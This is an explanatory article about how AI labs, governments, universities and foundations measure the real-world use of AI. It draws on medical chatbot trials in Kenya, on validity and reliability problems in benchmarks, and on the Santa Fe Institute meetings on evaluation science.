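# How frontier AI labs work with governments, non-profits and foundations to measure AI in use

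## What measuring AI in use means, and who takes part

Measuring AI in use means finding out what people ask AI systems for, what they get back, what they do with it, and whether anyone ends up better or worse off. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and write replies to what users type. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable of these models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Labs have long tested their models before release, and more recently they have begun working with government agencies, non-profits, foundations and universities to measure what happens afterwards. An early example was a meeting at the Santa Fe Institute in March 2025, which most frontier labs attended.

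An evaluation is any procedure that assigns a result to an AI system's ability, behaviour or effect. Much confusion comes from treating a result about one of these as a result about another. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates three layers: what the model can do, how people and the model behave together, and what follows for the wider world. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. Researchers can check a model's output to learn whether its statements are true, but they need experiments with people to learn whether people believe the statements, and studies of the systems around the model to learn how the statements spread. Medical advice is a better example because researchers have measured it at every layer, and the results at different layers don't match.

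### A model, a clinician and a patient

The easiest thing to measure is the model on its own, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In medicine, the tasks have mostly come from exams. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% relied on public benchmarks of this type, according to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025). HealthBench, a later benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to what patients type. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. OpenAI reports that its models' scores doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3. However, scores fall by a third when one counts a model's worst answers instead of its average.

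Clinicians using a model can score much lower than the model does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, randomly assigned to do so with or without GPT-4. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the median scores as 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Nobody tested why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, but the investigators suspected that they prompted it poorly and tended to dismiss suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

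Later work suggests that how clinicians and a model work together matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model each gave a diagnosis separately, and the model then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians averaged 82% to 85% this way, against 75% with their usual resources, a gain that testing the model alone could not have shown.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and asked independent physicians to look for errors in the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment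 errors.

The evidence on whether patients get better is thinner. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in the same chain, in which chance decided who got the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

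Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Even with that caveat, the description is generous, because the raw failure rate rose slightly. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told the reporter that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because failures are so rare in primary care. A panel of family physicians did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. The documented care therefore improved, but it is still unknown whether patients benefited. A small benefit remains possible, though a large one is unlikely.

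Measurement can also extend to effects on a workplace or a health system. In the same trial, antibiotic spending per patient was about 15 cents lower with the tool, while the model cost 4 cents, not counting the clinic's other costs of running the software. For a long time, few researchers studied these broader effects. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations considered people and the model together, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context.

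### Construct validity, external validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Alaa and colleagues explain it with a questionnaire for depression. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, as a thermometer measures temperature, so they ask about its signs. A questionnaire that asked mostly about sleep and appetite and neglected low mood might still predict who gets a diagnosis, but it would measure depression poorly. Alaa and colleagues raise a similar doubt about licensing exams, which examiners refined over decades by watching how human candidates perform. They see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for a language model.

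Tests that use medical images provide a plain example of failed measurement. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer properly without them. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, the score fell to 20%, which suggests that the model had been picking up clues from the familiar set of options. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in frontier models from late 2025, which kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, on average, without any images. Some of that accuracy presumably comes from guessing, and some of the questions may not need the image, but either way the score is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

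*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address whether scores track clinical performance. The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

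A sound test can also be used to support an unsound claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) discusses GPQA, a set of 448 science questions of which experts with doctorates get only 65% right. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning would need evidence from other subjects and other kinds of task.

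External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Patients use a chat window, but most outside researchers send test questions through an API, a connection that lets their software query the model, because typing thousands of questions by hand is impractical. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent the same 50 patient questions through both. With GPT-5.3, replies averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and 98% of the ChatGPT replies invited the user to continue, compared with 71% of the API replies. With GPT-5.4, the API replies invited the user to continue more often, so researchers cannot apply a fixed correction. The clinical content differed much less, but this is only partly reassuring because the team tested without memory, chat history or medical records, which make ChatGPT differ from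 one patient to another.

Even rewording a test case can change the result. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports an experiment with rewritten patient cases. On the cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions, two open models lost between 12.5 and 19.5 percentage points of accuracy in deciding whether a patient needed a visit, a test or a referral. Both are far smaller than the models frontier labs sell, so the drop may be a different size in those. The Kenyan trial is also limited. Agweyu and colleagues studied one version of one model, in one private chain of city clinics whose standards were already good.

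Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and repeated them about ten days later. The clinical advice was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1, which gave inconsistent advice on the other 23 questions.

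The companies may have changed their models between the two rounds, and the team could not check. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a stricter experiment. The researchers sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments five times a day on two consecutive days, with randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Twelve of the 14 still gave different labels to the same request. A single benchmark run is therefore only one sample of the possible results, yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Human judgments also vary. When Bean and colleagues reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

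### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes all of this harder. In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, David Collingridge of the University of Aston described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time wide use has made the effects visible, institutions and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

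Medical AI fits the pattern fairly well. A lab can run an exam-style benchmark before release, when it is still easy to hold a model back, but this is the least informative measurement about patients. Mateen estimates that detecting a small benefit for patients would take a six-figure number of them, which is hard to assemble before a tool is widely used.

AI complicates this because models change faster than studies finish. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and by the time the journal accepted the article in June 2026, OpenAI had released several newer versions. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and by August ChatGPT no longer offered it. A lab can replace a model overnight, which partly eases the dilemma, but the staffing and routines that a clinic has built around having one are much harder to replace.

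Other fields test products before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Covid vaccines. Reports to a US database of side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation, and this was followed by a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Such monitoring requires both data and the power to act on them, and in AI different parties hold the data and the power.

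### What each party has and lacks

Labs hold the models and the usage logs, which are records of people's conversations with those models. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the ChatGPT that a patient sees, and they cannot know what millions of users ask unless a lab lets them. But labs are not independent, because they sell the product they measure. Of the 18 names on the study by Korom and colleagues, seven belong to OpenAI staff and ten to Penda staff. That is a reason to read the study carefully, but not enough reason to dismiss it. The same team reported no significant difference in how many patients felt better, and the later trial, over which OpenAI had no say, found much the same pattern of better recorded care with no clear change for patients.

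Governments have legal powers, official statistics that cover people who never use a chatbot as well as those who do, and knowledge of security threats that few others are allowed to see. They generally lack usage logs, and their legal powers are limited. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they may be judging products they want to buy from companies they want to succeed.

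Universities and non-profits offer independence and skill in designing trials and validating questionnaires, but they are short of access and money. Running HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the team use their models for free. Such favours create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who needs a lab's access or credits has a reason not to offend it.

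Foundations bring money and can offer rsival labs and regulators a place to meet. They have no models, logs or legal powers. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. A foundation wants the projects it backs to turn out well, and it can also fund the news outlets that report on them. NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported on the trial in a story that Michigan Public carried. The Gates Foundation supports NPR's global health team, and NPR disclosed the link.

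### Kinds of evidence and the questions they suit

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) matches evidence to the question a decision-maker has. For example, a manager cannot learn from a benchmark score whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. The same approach works for the evidence that labs and outside bodies produce.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
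|---|---|---|
| Meetings and theories of measurement | What is worth measuring, and how would anyone know that the measure works? | What happens in actual use |
| Model tests by governments and non-profits | What can a model do under set conditions? | What people do with its answers |
| Randomised trials | What difference does having the tool make? | Rare or slow effects, other places, newer models |
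| Usage statistics from labs | What do people use a lab's models for, and how often? | What happened after the conversation ended |
| Outside studies of private conversations | What do researchers from outside the lab find in its logs? | Use of other companies' models |
| Surveys, official statistics and legally required reports | Who uses AI and who does not, what do they say about it, and what must companies disclose? | Whether AI caused the changes that people report |

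## The Santa Fe Institute meetings, 2025 and 2026

In 2024, scientists at Google DeepMind asked the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, how to evaluate AI models that engage actively with the world. The institute specialises in complexity science, the study of systems such as economies, ecosystems and the human body, whose many parts interact in ways that nobody could predict from any one part. William Tracy, the institute's vice president for applied complexity, thought that AI in use raised the same kind of question. The request led to two meetings of several days each, in March 2025 and June 2026, with smaller events in between. The meetings are useful mainly as evidence of what labs and outside bodies thought was worth measuring and where they disagreed, since nobody went to them to collect data.

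### The meeting of March 2025

The first meeting, "Measuring AI in the World", ran from 12 to 14 March 2025 and was closed to the public. William Isaac, Kristian Lum and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind organised it with Tracy. Two philanthropic funders, the Siegel Family Endowment and the Omidyar Network, supported it with grants.

In its announcement, the Santa Fe Institute said the aim was to lay the foundations of an evaluation science for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The organisers planned to draw on complexity science and metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists define units, calibrate instruments against shared references and estimate how far off a reading might be. A kilogram is the same in Nairobi and New Mexico because scales in both places trace back to one definition. AI testing has nothing comparable. Two benchmarks may both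 be described as testing medical reasoning, but nobody can convert a score on one into a score on the other. The organisers also wanted to borrow and standardise methods from related fields, identify problems unique to AI, and produce a toolkit of methods.

According to the institute's later report, most frontier labs sent representatives, and people from governments, non-profits and foundations also came. The report does not list the labs, and the only lab employee it names, apart from the DeepMind organisers, is Maximilian Nickel, a scientist at Meta AI. A guest who wrote about the meeting in The Point, an American magazine of essays, recognised computer scientists, social scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers, most of them from universities. Both accounts can be right, since a handful of people is enough to represent most frontier labs, but academics seem to have done much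 of the talking.

### Feedback loops and evolutionary transitions

Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University and an external professor at the institute, argued that anyone measuring AI's effects on society has to think like a complexity researcher. She wanted them to measure feedback loops, non-equilibria and self-organisation.

Hiring illustrates these terms. Suppose job applicants start writing their cover letters with a chatbot. Employers receive more polished letters, stop trusting them and rely on tests instead, and applicants then change how they prepare, which creates a feedback loop. While this continues, the job market is out of equilibrium, so a measurement taken in March may no longer hold in September, even if the chatbot has not changed. Self-organisation would occur if employers across an industry settled on the same test without anyone planning it.

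Such effects are hard to measure with the usual methods. Researchers could give half the applicants a chatbot and compare how many in each half found work. But once employers distrust all cover letters, applicants without the chatbot suffer too, and comparing the two halves would not reveal the damage. Neither would a benchmark. Eliassi-Rad was therefore right about what a good measurement would need to capture. It is harder to say how to capture it, and neither the institute's report nor the essay in The Point describes anyone measuring a feedback loop.

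Another speaker, a theoretical biophysicist with a long-standing post at the institute, compared the development of AI with the history of life. Simple components have combined into more complex architectures, from bacteria to organs to organisms and then cities. Each architecture limits what life can do, and getting past that limit takes a radically different architecture. Biologists can recognise these transitions afterwards, but the speaker said they have no good theories of what lies beyond the next limit. If AI develops in the same way, tests written for today's systems may not measure what their successors can do.

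This is an analogy, and how far it applies depends on whether AI has barriers of this kind. A policy and forecasting expert at the meeting gave a less speculative reason to expect surprises. Training a model on everything seems to work better than optimising it for a few uses, so models acquire abilities that nobody intended. On either view, a list of tests fixed in advance will miss something.

Complexity science and metrology were the two halves of the announced approach, but neither account of the meeting mentions metrology. Participants may well have discussed it, but the public record contains no proposal for a unit, a reference standard or a way of stating the uncertainty of an AI evaluation.

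### Disagreement over "intelligence"

The essay in The Point is the best source on what people disagreed about. A French translation, Divergences' *Systèmes complexes* (2025), dates the original to 16 October 2025. The writer works at an AI company, studying AI's effects on society, and is probably Saffron Huang of Anthropic. Huang lists The Point among the magazines she has written for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Saffron Huang*, confirms that she works on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which fits the job described in the essay. This evidence is circumstantial, but if the writer is Huang, the guest already had ties to the hosts, because she used to work at DeepMind and has published with Weidinger.

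The disagreement began in the opening session, when someone objected that technologists define intelligence as the ability to complete tasks. A cognitive scientist called this definition conceptually shallow. A professor agreed, and said that a system was not intelligent unless it could move fluidly through the world and choose its own tasks, as a person does. The essayist wondered why choosing tasks was not simply another task. This objection is fair, because researchers can score a system's choices like anything else if they can observe whether it chooses well. Otherwise, they have nothing to measure under the stricter definition.

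The same professor had just presented an analysis of an AI that plays a board game. She showed that it had memorised patterns rather than working out compact, abstract rules, and concluded that it lacked the kind of understanding people have. The institute's report also mentions a talk, perhaps the same one, that challenged the popular idea that frontier models have a robust world model. A world model is an internal representation of how things work, which a system can use to make predictions about new situations.

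A system that has learned the rules of a game and one that has memorised many positions may score equally well on familiar positions, so a test needs unfamiliar ones to tell them apart. However, an AI that plays one board game is weak evidence about the large language models of 2025, let alone later ones. The essayist instead questioned whether people rely on abstractions as much as the argument assumes. Much human thinking may also be loose association.

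Participants then spent hours discussing how to test for intelligence. They suggested more controlled experiments, scoring guides based on cognitive science, and checks on how a model reached its answer as well as whether it was right. They kept returning to the fact that people once thought chess and speech recognition required intelligence but decided, once machines mastered them, that shortcuts had been enough. Some participants therefore asked what evaluation everyone could accept in advance and leave unchanged afterwards, but nobody had an answer.

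On the second morning, a senior academic questioned the value of testing AI systems. Nobody would give an IQ test to Marie Curie or Albert Einstein, he said, and a precocious fourteen-year-old would probably beat Einstein at it. There is no generally accepted test of expert work, and even peer review has many critics. This is a good argument for looking at what a system accomplishes, but a weaker one against testing. Medical schools still examine students before letting them treat patients, though nobody thinks the exams measure all of a doctor's ability.

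Chris Kempes, a professor at the institute, criticized the claims people make about AI. Some say that large language models are already conscious, although there is no complete science of consciousness even in animals. Kempes argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so the field should either withdraw such claims or invent new quantitative measurements to support them. A participant in the essay also cites this maxim, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. The demand is reasonable for claims about consciousness, but it matters less for the claims that schools and clinics need to check, such as whether a tool reduces errors, because ordinary evidence is enough for those.

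Part of the difficulty was the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Many labs aim to build it. One participant called the pursuit of a general-purpose system a "fool's errand", arguing that generality leads away from any particular user or context. Another asked whether the group could evaluate the systems as they are, without reference to AGI.

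That was probably the debate's most useful suggestion for measuring AI in use. The researchers who studied AI Consult in Nairobi counted diagnostic errors and treatment failures without having to decide whether GPT-4o was intelligent. The essayist doubted that anyone could define intelligence rigorously enough to build a test on it, and was unsure about social scientists' common advice to define a concept before measuring it. The doubt is justified for "intelligence", but the advice still works well for narrower concepts, such as a missed diagnosis.

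The institute has continued the argument about intelligence in a separately funded project with a different purpose. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the institute, and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, convened a working group on cognitive science and AGI from 31 March to 2 April 2026. The institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) describes it as the third of six meetings funded by a gift from Daniel Tierney, an institute trustee. The group examined whether AI companies' proposed definitions of AGI are coherent and how far they overlap with what cognitive scientists mean by intelligence.

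Mitchell criticizes companies for treating intelligence as something they can break down into small tasks, and says that success on benchmarks often fails to carry over to the real world. Cognitive scientists tend to avoid a single definition of intelligence and compare abilities through experiments. Krakauer added that art and science, which people pursue out of open-ended curiosity, are particularly hard to reduce to tasks. The members disagreed on some points but planned to write a position paper together.

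### Watching AI after release

In the last sessions, participants split into small groups to work on specific topics. The essayist's group wrote notes on how to evaluate AI's effects on society after release. It suggested incident reporting systems that catalogue problems as they occur, and citizen science, in which members of the public help collect evidence. It also wanted measurement methods that could change with the technology, so that researchers would not have to choose all their questions at the start.

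Testing before release catches many problems, but no test environment can reproduce the number of people who will use a model or the variety of things they will try. The essayist gives the example of a customer service chatbot that, with the right prompt, offers to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. He or she connects this with the Collingridge dilemma and suggests that people may have to release AI before they can understand it. Incident reports could shorten the time between a harm and its discovery, though they would not remove the dilemma.

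One gap in the plan is that a catalogue of incidents shows what can go wrong but not how often. Fifty reports would be alarming among a thousand users but might be negligible among ten million, so an outside body running the system would need figures from the labs' usage logs. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention any lab offering them.

Before the March 2025 meeting, labs were already measuring how people used AI after its release. In 2024, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team published its method for studying patterns across millions of conversations, then called Clio and now Anthropic Insights. Labs' later work of this kind is therefore not evidence that the meeting influenced them.

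### From measurement to institutions

The institute reported back on the meeting less than two weeks later, in a one-hour online session on 25 March that was also closed to the public. Weidinger, Kempes, Mitchell and Eamon Duede, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, spoke at the session, which the Santa Fe Institute's *ACtioN Briefing* (2025) describes. ACtioN is the institute's Applied Complexity Network, through which it works with people in business and other fields.

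The next meeting took place at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London on 16 June 2025. Conor Griffin and Julian Jacobs, of DeepMind's policy research staff, organised it with Tracy and the network's director, Casey Cox. Its themes were trust and social life, employment and wages, education, and science. The Santa Fe Institute's *AI’s Impact on Social and Economic Distributions* (2025) lists the people who opened the discussions, including the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek, the journalist Gillian Tett and the chief executive of the educational publisher McGraw Hill. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so readers cannot learn what any of them argued.

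A second online session followed on 22 July, with an economist from Google as discussant. The Santa Fe Institute's *ACtioN Briefing*, in its notice for that session, credits the March meeting with raising "key challenges and conceptual frameworks" on which the London discussion built, but does not describe the frameworks. The organisers had asked in March how to measure AI in use, but by June the discussion was about what AI might do to jobs and schools, a question that good measurements would help to answer.

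Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the institute jointly sponsored the meeting of 1 to 3 June 2026, "AI and Multi-scale Human Intelligence". Part of an Omidyar Network grant also supported it. Four of the six organisers were lab employees. Isaac, Weidinger and Tracy returned, and Tyna Eloundou and David Robinson of OpenAI joined them, along with Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College.

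The Santa Fe Institute's *AI and Multi-scale Human Intelligence* (2026) describes the event as an expansion of the 2025 meeting, but few of the event's questions are about measurement. The organisers asked which ways of working with AI erode human expertise, who bears political responsibility when people and AI systems make decisions together, and what would support human dignity if intelligence were no longer distinctively human. They hoped to identify where society might need new oversight, institutions or a redistribution of power, including steps that leaders at the event could take themselves.

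Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the sponsors, which makes that last aim more practical, because they can change products and policies that academics alone could not. It also makes the meeting less independent, because both companies hold some of the power that the participants were to discuss redistributing.

Stanger and Tracy ran a second part from 3 to 5 June with money from the Omidyar Network, and no lab employees were among the organisers. The Santa Fe Institute's *Epistemic Institutions in the Age of AI* (2026) describes its subject as how universities, churches, unions and similar bodies could keep their role in helping people to learn and form beliefs. The organisers asked whether such bodies could adopt common standards or build open-source tools to counterbalance large technology companies. Separating the two parts gave critics of the labs a setting that the labs did not sponsor.

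The results of the June 2026 meetings are unknown. The institute wrote its descriptions before the meetings took place, so they cover only what it planned and hoped to achieve.

### What the meetings produced

The documented results of the meetings are contacts, an agenda and more meetings. The contacts lasted, since some participants met again in London and OpenAI joined as a co-sponsor in 2026. The agenda is fairly clear from the essay, which ends its account of the discussions with a call for evaluations that are systematic but suited to a particular context. The organisers had set out to assemble a toolkit of methods, but the institute's accounts do not mention one, nor do they credit the meetings with a paper, a standard or a dataset.

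In December 2025, Scott Page, who studies complexity at the University of Michigan, led an online seminar for industry professionals on when AI adds value to a decision. His talk is the closest thing the meetings have to a product. The Santa Fe Institute's *ACtioN Academy engages industry leaders on AI and complexity* (2026) traces it to the series of events on measuring AI. Page also introduced a recent paper on AI in organisational decisions, but the institute does not credit the paper to the series. Part of the discussion was about why people must reason through a decision themselves before they can judge an AI's suggestion.

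Several publications cover similar subjects and could be mistaken for results of the meetings. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues' 2025 paper has "evaluation science" in its title, a phrase also used in the announcement of the March meeting, but the institute does not present the paper as a result of that meeting. Mitchell published *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* in 2026. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* describes a September 2025 paper on a theme similar to the biophysicist's talk. Conversations in Santa Fe may have influenced any of these, but a shared topic is poor evidence that they did, because people who attend a meeting on a subject are usually working on it already.

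Almost all the evidence about the quality of the meetings comes from people with a reason to think well of them. Isaac, who helped to organise the March meeting, expected it to be a catalyst for the field. Nickel, a guest, called it a great success that had advanced understanding and fostered a community. The institute reported that lab representatives saw "tangible progress", but the quotations it printed do not identify any test that anyone changed. It also reported that complexity science was useful to AI leaders, which is not a neutral finding, because Tracy had said openly that the institute wanted to promote complexity thinking among them.

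The essay is more convincing than the institute's account because it is less flattering. The writer describes people who disagreed on basic definitions, distrusted each other's methods, and finished with principles but no clear idea of what to do next. The essay also supports parts of the institute's account, since both describe a talk on evolutionary transitions and an appeal for extraordinary evidence. Together they are good evidence of what people discussed, but not of how many participants held each view, because nobody took a vote or published minutes. Neither covers what happened inside the labs afterwards.

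The central complaint has persisted since the first meeting. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. To show that the meetings had helped with this or any other measurement problem, a lab would need to name an evaluation that it added, dropped or redesigned because of what its staff heard there.

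## Theories of measurement by lab and outside researchers

In March 2025, the month of the first Santa Fe meeting, Weidinger and colleagues called for an evaluation science. Two of the ten writers were at Google DeepMind, one each at Anthropic, Microsoft Research and Hugging Face (a company that hosts openly available models), and five at universities. They argue that fixed benchmarks, which labs use to promote new models, are a poor guide to how AI performs once people use it. The lab employees were criticising a habit of their own employers, which gives their criticism some weight, but the paper does not commit any lab to change.

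In their view, a science needs testable theories, instruments that give consistent results, and a practice of refining both. They looked for precedents in industries that learned to test their products after crises, and drew lessons about real-world performance, refining metrics and building institutions.

### Lessons from drugs, cars and food

Tests improved safety in other industries because they tracked real risks. Drug companies test drugs in stages before selling them, and reports of problems in use, like those behind the Covid vaccine warning, can improve later tests. When reports about medical devices revealed failures that differed by race, US health officials responded with guidance on whom trials of such devices should include. Weidinger and colleagues want monitoring of AI in use to improve AI tests in the same way. If monitoring showed that people often misunderstand code that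 a model writes, for example, benchmark designers could start testing whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

The comparison with drugs is limited. A drug has an approved purpose and a dose, while developers deliberately leave a chatbot's purpose open, its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and people may form a relationship with it over months. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge these differences. Side-effect reporting also relies on somebody noticing the harm, but a person who gets a wrong answer about tax may never find out it was wrong.

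Their next lesson is that people rarely measure the right thing at first. The car industry initially blamed drivers for accidents, which led to driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to seatbelts and car design, and manufacturers became responsible for "crashworthiness". European rules later widened the term to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Instruments improve in a similar way. Early thermometers gave inconsistent readings until their makers found a reliable liquid, and reconciling those readings taught scientists more about temperature.

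When researchers refine a measure by redefining it, they can no longer compare new results with old ones, a drawback the paper does not discuss at length. This matters more for AI than for cars because AI models change so quickly that a trend may be the most useful thing a measure can provide.

The case for institutions rests on two American agencies. At the start of the twentieth century, Harvey Wiley, a chemist at the Department of Agriculture, ran experiments over several years in which volunteers known as the Poison Squad ate suspect food chemicals. Weidinger and colleagues argue that Wiley needed a central agency to do this work, but they wrongly place it at the Food and Drug Administration, which they date to a 1938 law. The government still paid for the experiments, so the point about resources holds, but the evidence came before the regulator and helped to create it. That is a more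 encouraging precedent for a field whose regulators are new.

The road-safety example is stronger. A 1966 law set up what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose monitoring led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. The agency later estimated that safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This figure is not an estimate of what measurement achieved, because the period begins before the agency existed and testing was only part of the effort. Ralph Nader, who campaigned for the law, gave much of the credit to the enforcement of government standards. AI evaluators who find a defect usually have no similar enforcement to rely on.

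### Newer counts

Weidinger and colleagues cite a count, now three years old, in which under 6% of evaluations considered people and the model together. The closest newer counts use different categories, so they cannot show whether the share has risen. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about an invented conversation. Only 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) surveyed tests of AI for data analysis and found that most examine whether AI can replace the analyst, while few examine the many ways the two might share the work. It cites an exception from 2023, in which commercial models needed a median of 2.4 human corrections per task and open-source models needed five to eight. Those models are long out of date,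 but an employer could still use the number of corrections as a measure.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impact, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. However, only developers can say with authority where their data came from or what they pay content moderators. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a rule. The study leaves out effects on users and society, which depend on how people use a model.

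Running fixed tests has probably become much cheaper. The 2022 HELM run took 20,000 chip-hours and $38,000 in fees. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using about 1,050 hours on newer, faster chips. The comparison is loose because the tests also differ and the newer figure excludes fees for commercial models. Cheaper computing does little to lower the cost of studies that have to recruit people.

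### From a concept to a number

Weidinger and colleagues explain why measurement should improve but say little about how to build a measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, explain how in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as democracy or ideology. "Reasoning" and "harm" pose similar problems, so Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

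The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs researchers will look for. Measurement instruments are the procedures for finding and counting those signs, such as instructions for human raters. Measurements are the results. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to skip the second level and go straight from the background concept to the instruments. For example, two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so nobody can say exactly what the scores measure.

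In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) write every measurement task as a sentence with four parts: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. They argue that all four parts need definitions, not just the concept. If a team wants to know how often ordinary users see stereotypes but samples from testers who were trying to provoke them, it will greatly overestimate the problem.

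Both groups use demeaning or stereotyping text as the example for their steps. The same steps work for the three levels of misinformation that Weidinger and colleagues distinguish: accuracy, belief and spread. A health agency, for example, could use them to find out whether a chatbot misinforms people about vaccines.

**Factual accuracy.** The background concept includes lies, honest mistakes, outdated advice and true statements that mislead. The agency might decide that a reply contains misinformation if it asserts at least one statement that current official guidance contradicts. It would also have to specify that quoting a myth to correct it does not count. The instrument could be two clinicians who label each reply separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The instances are replies, each read with its question, and the population is all vaccine questions the public asked in a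 given month. If the clinicians found misinformation in 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, the measurement would be 3%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point.

When the agency measures belief, the instances are people, and the clinicians' labels cannot help. The agency could randomly assign volunteers to read either a false reply or an accurate one, and ask them before and after to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the false claim is to be true. If the average rises by 10 points among those who read the false reply and falls by 2 among the others, the effect is 12 points. This method defines belief as what people tell a researcher. An agency that cares about missed vaccinations might prefer to define it by what people do, which would take longer to observe.

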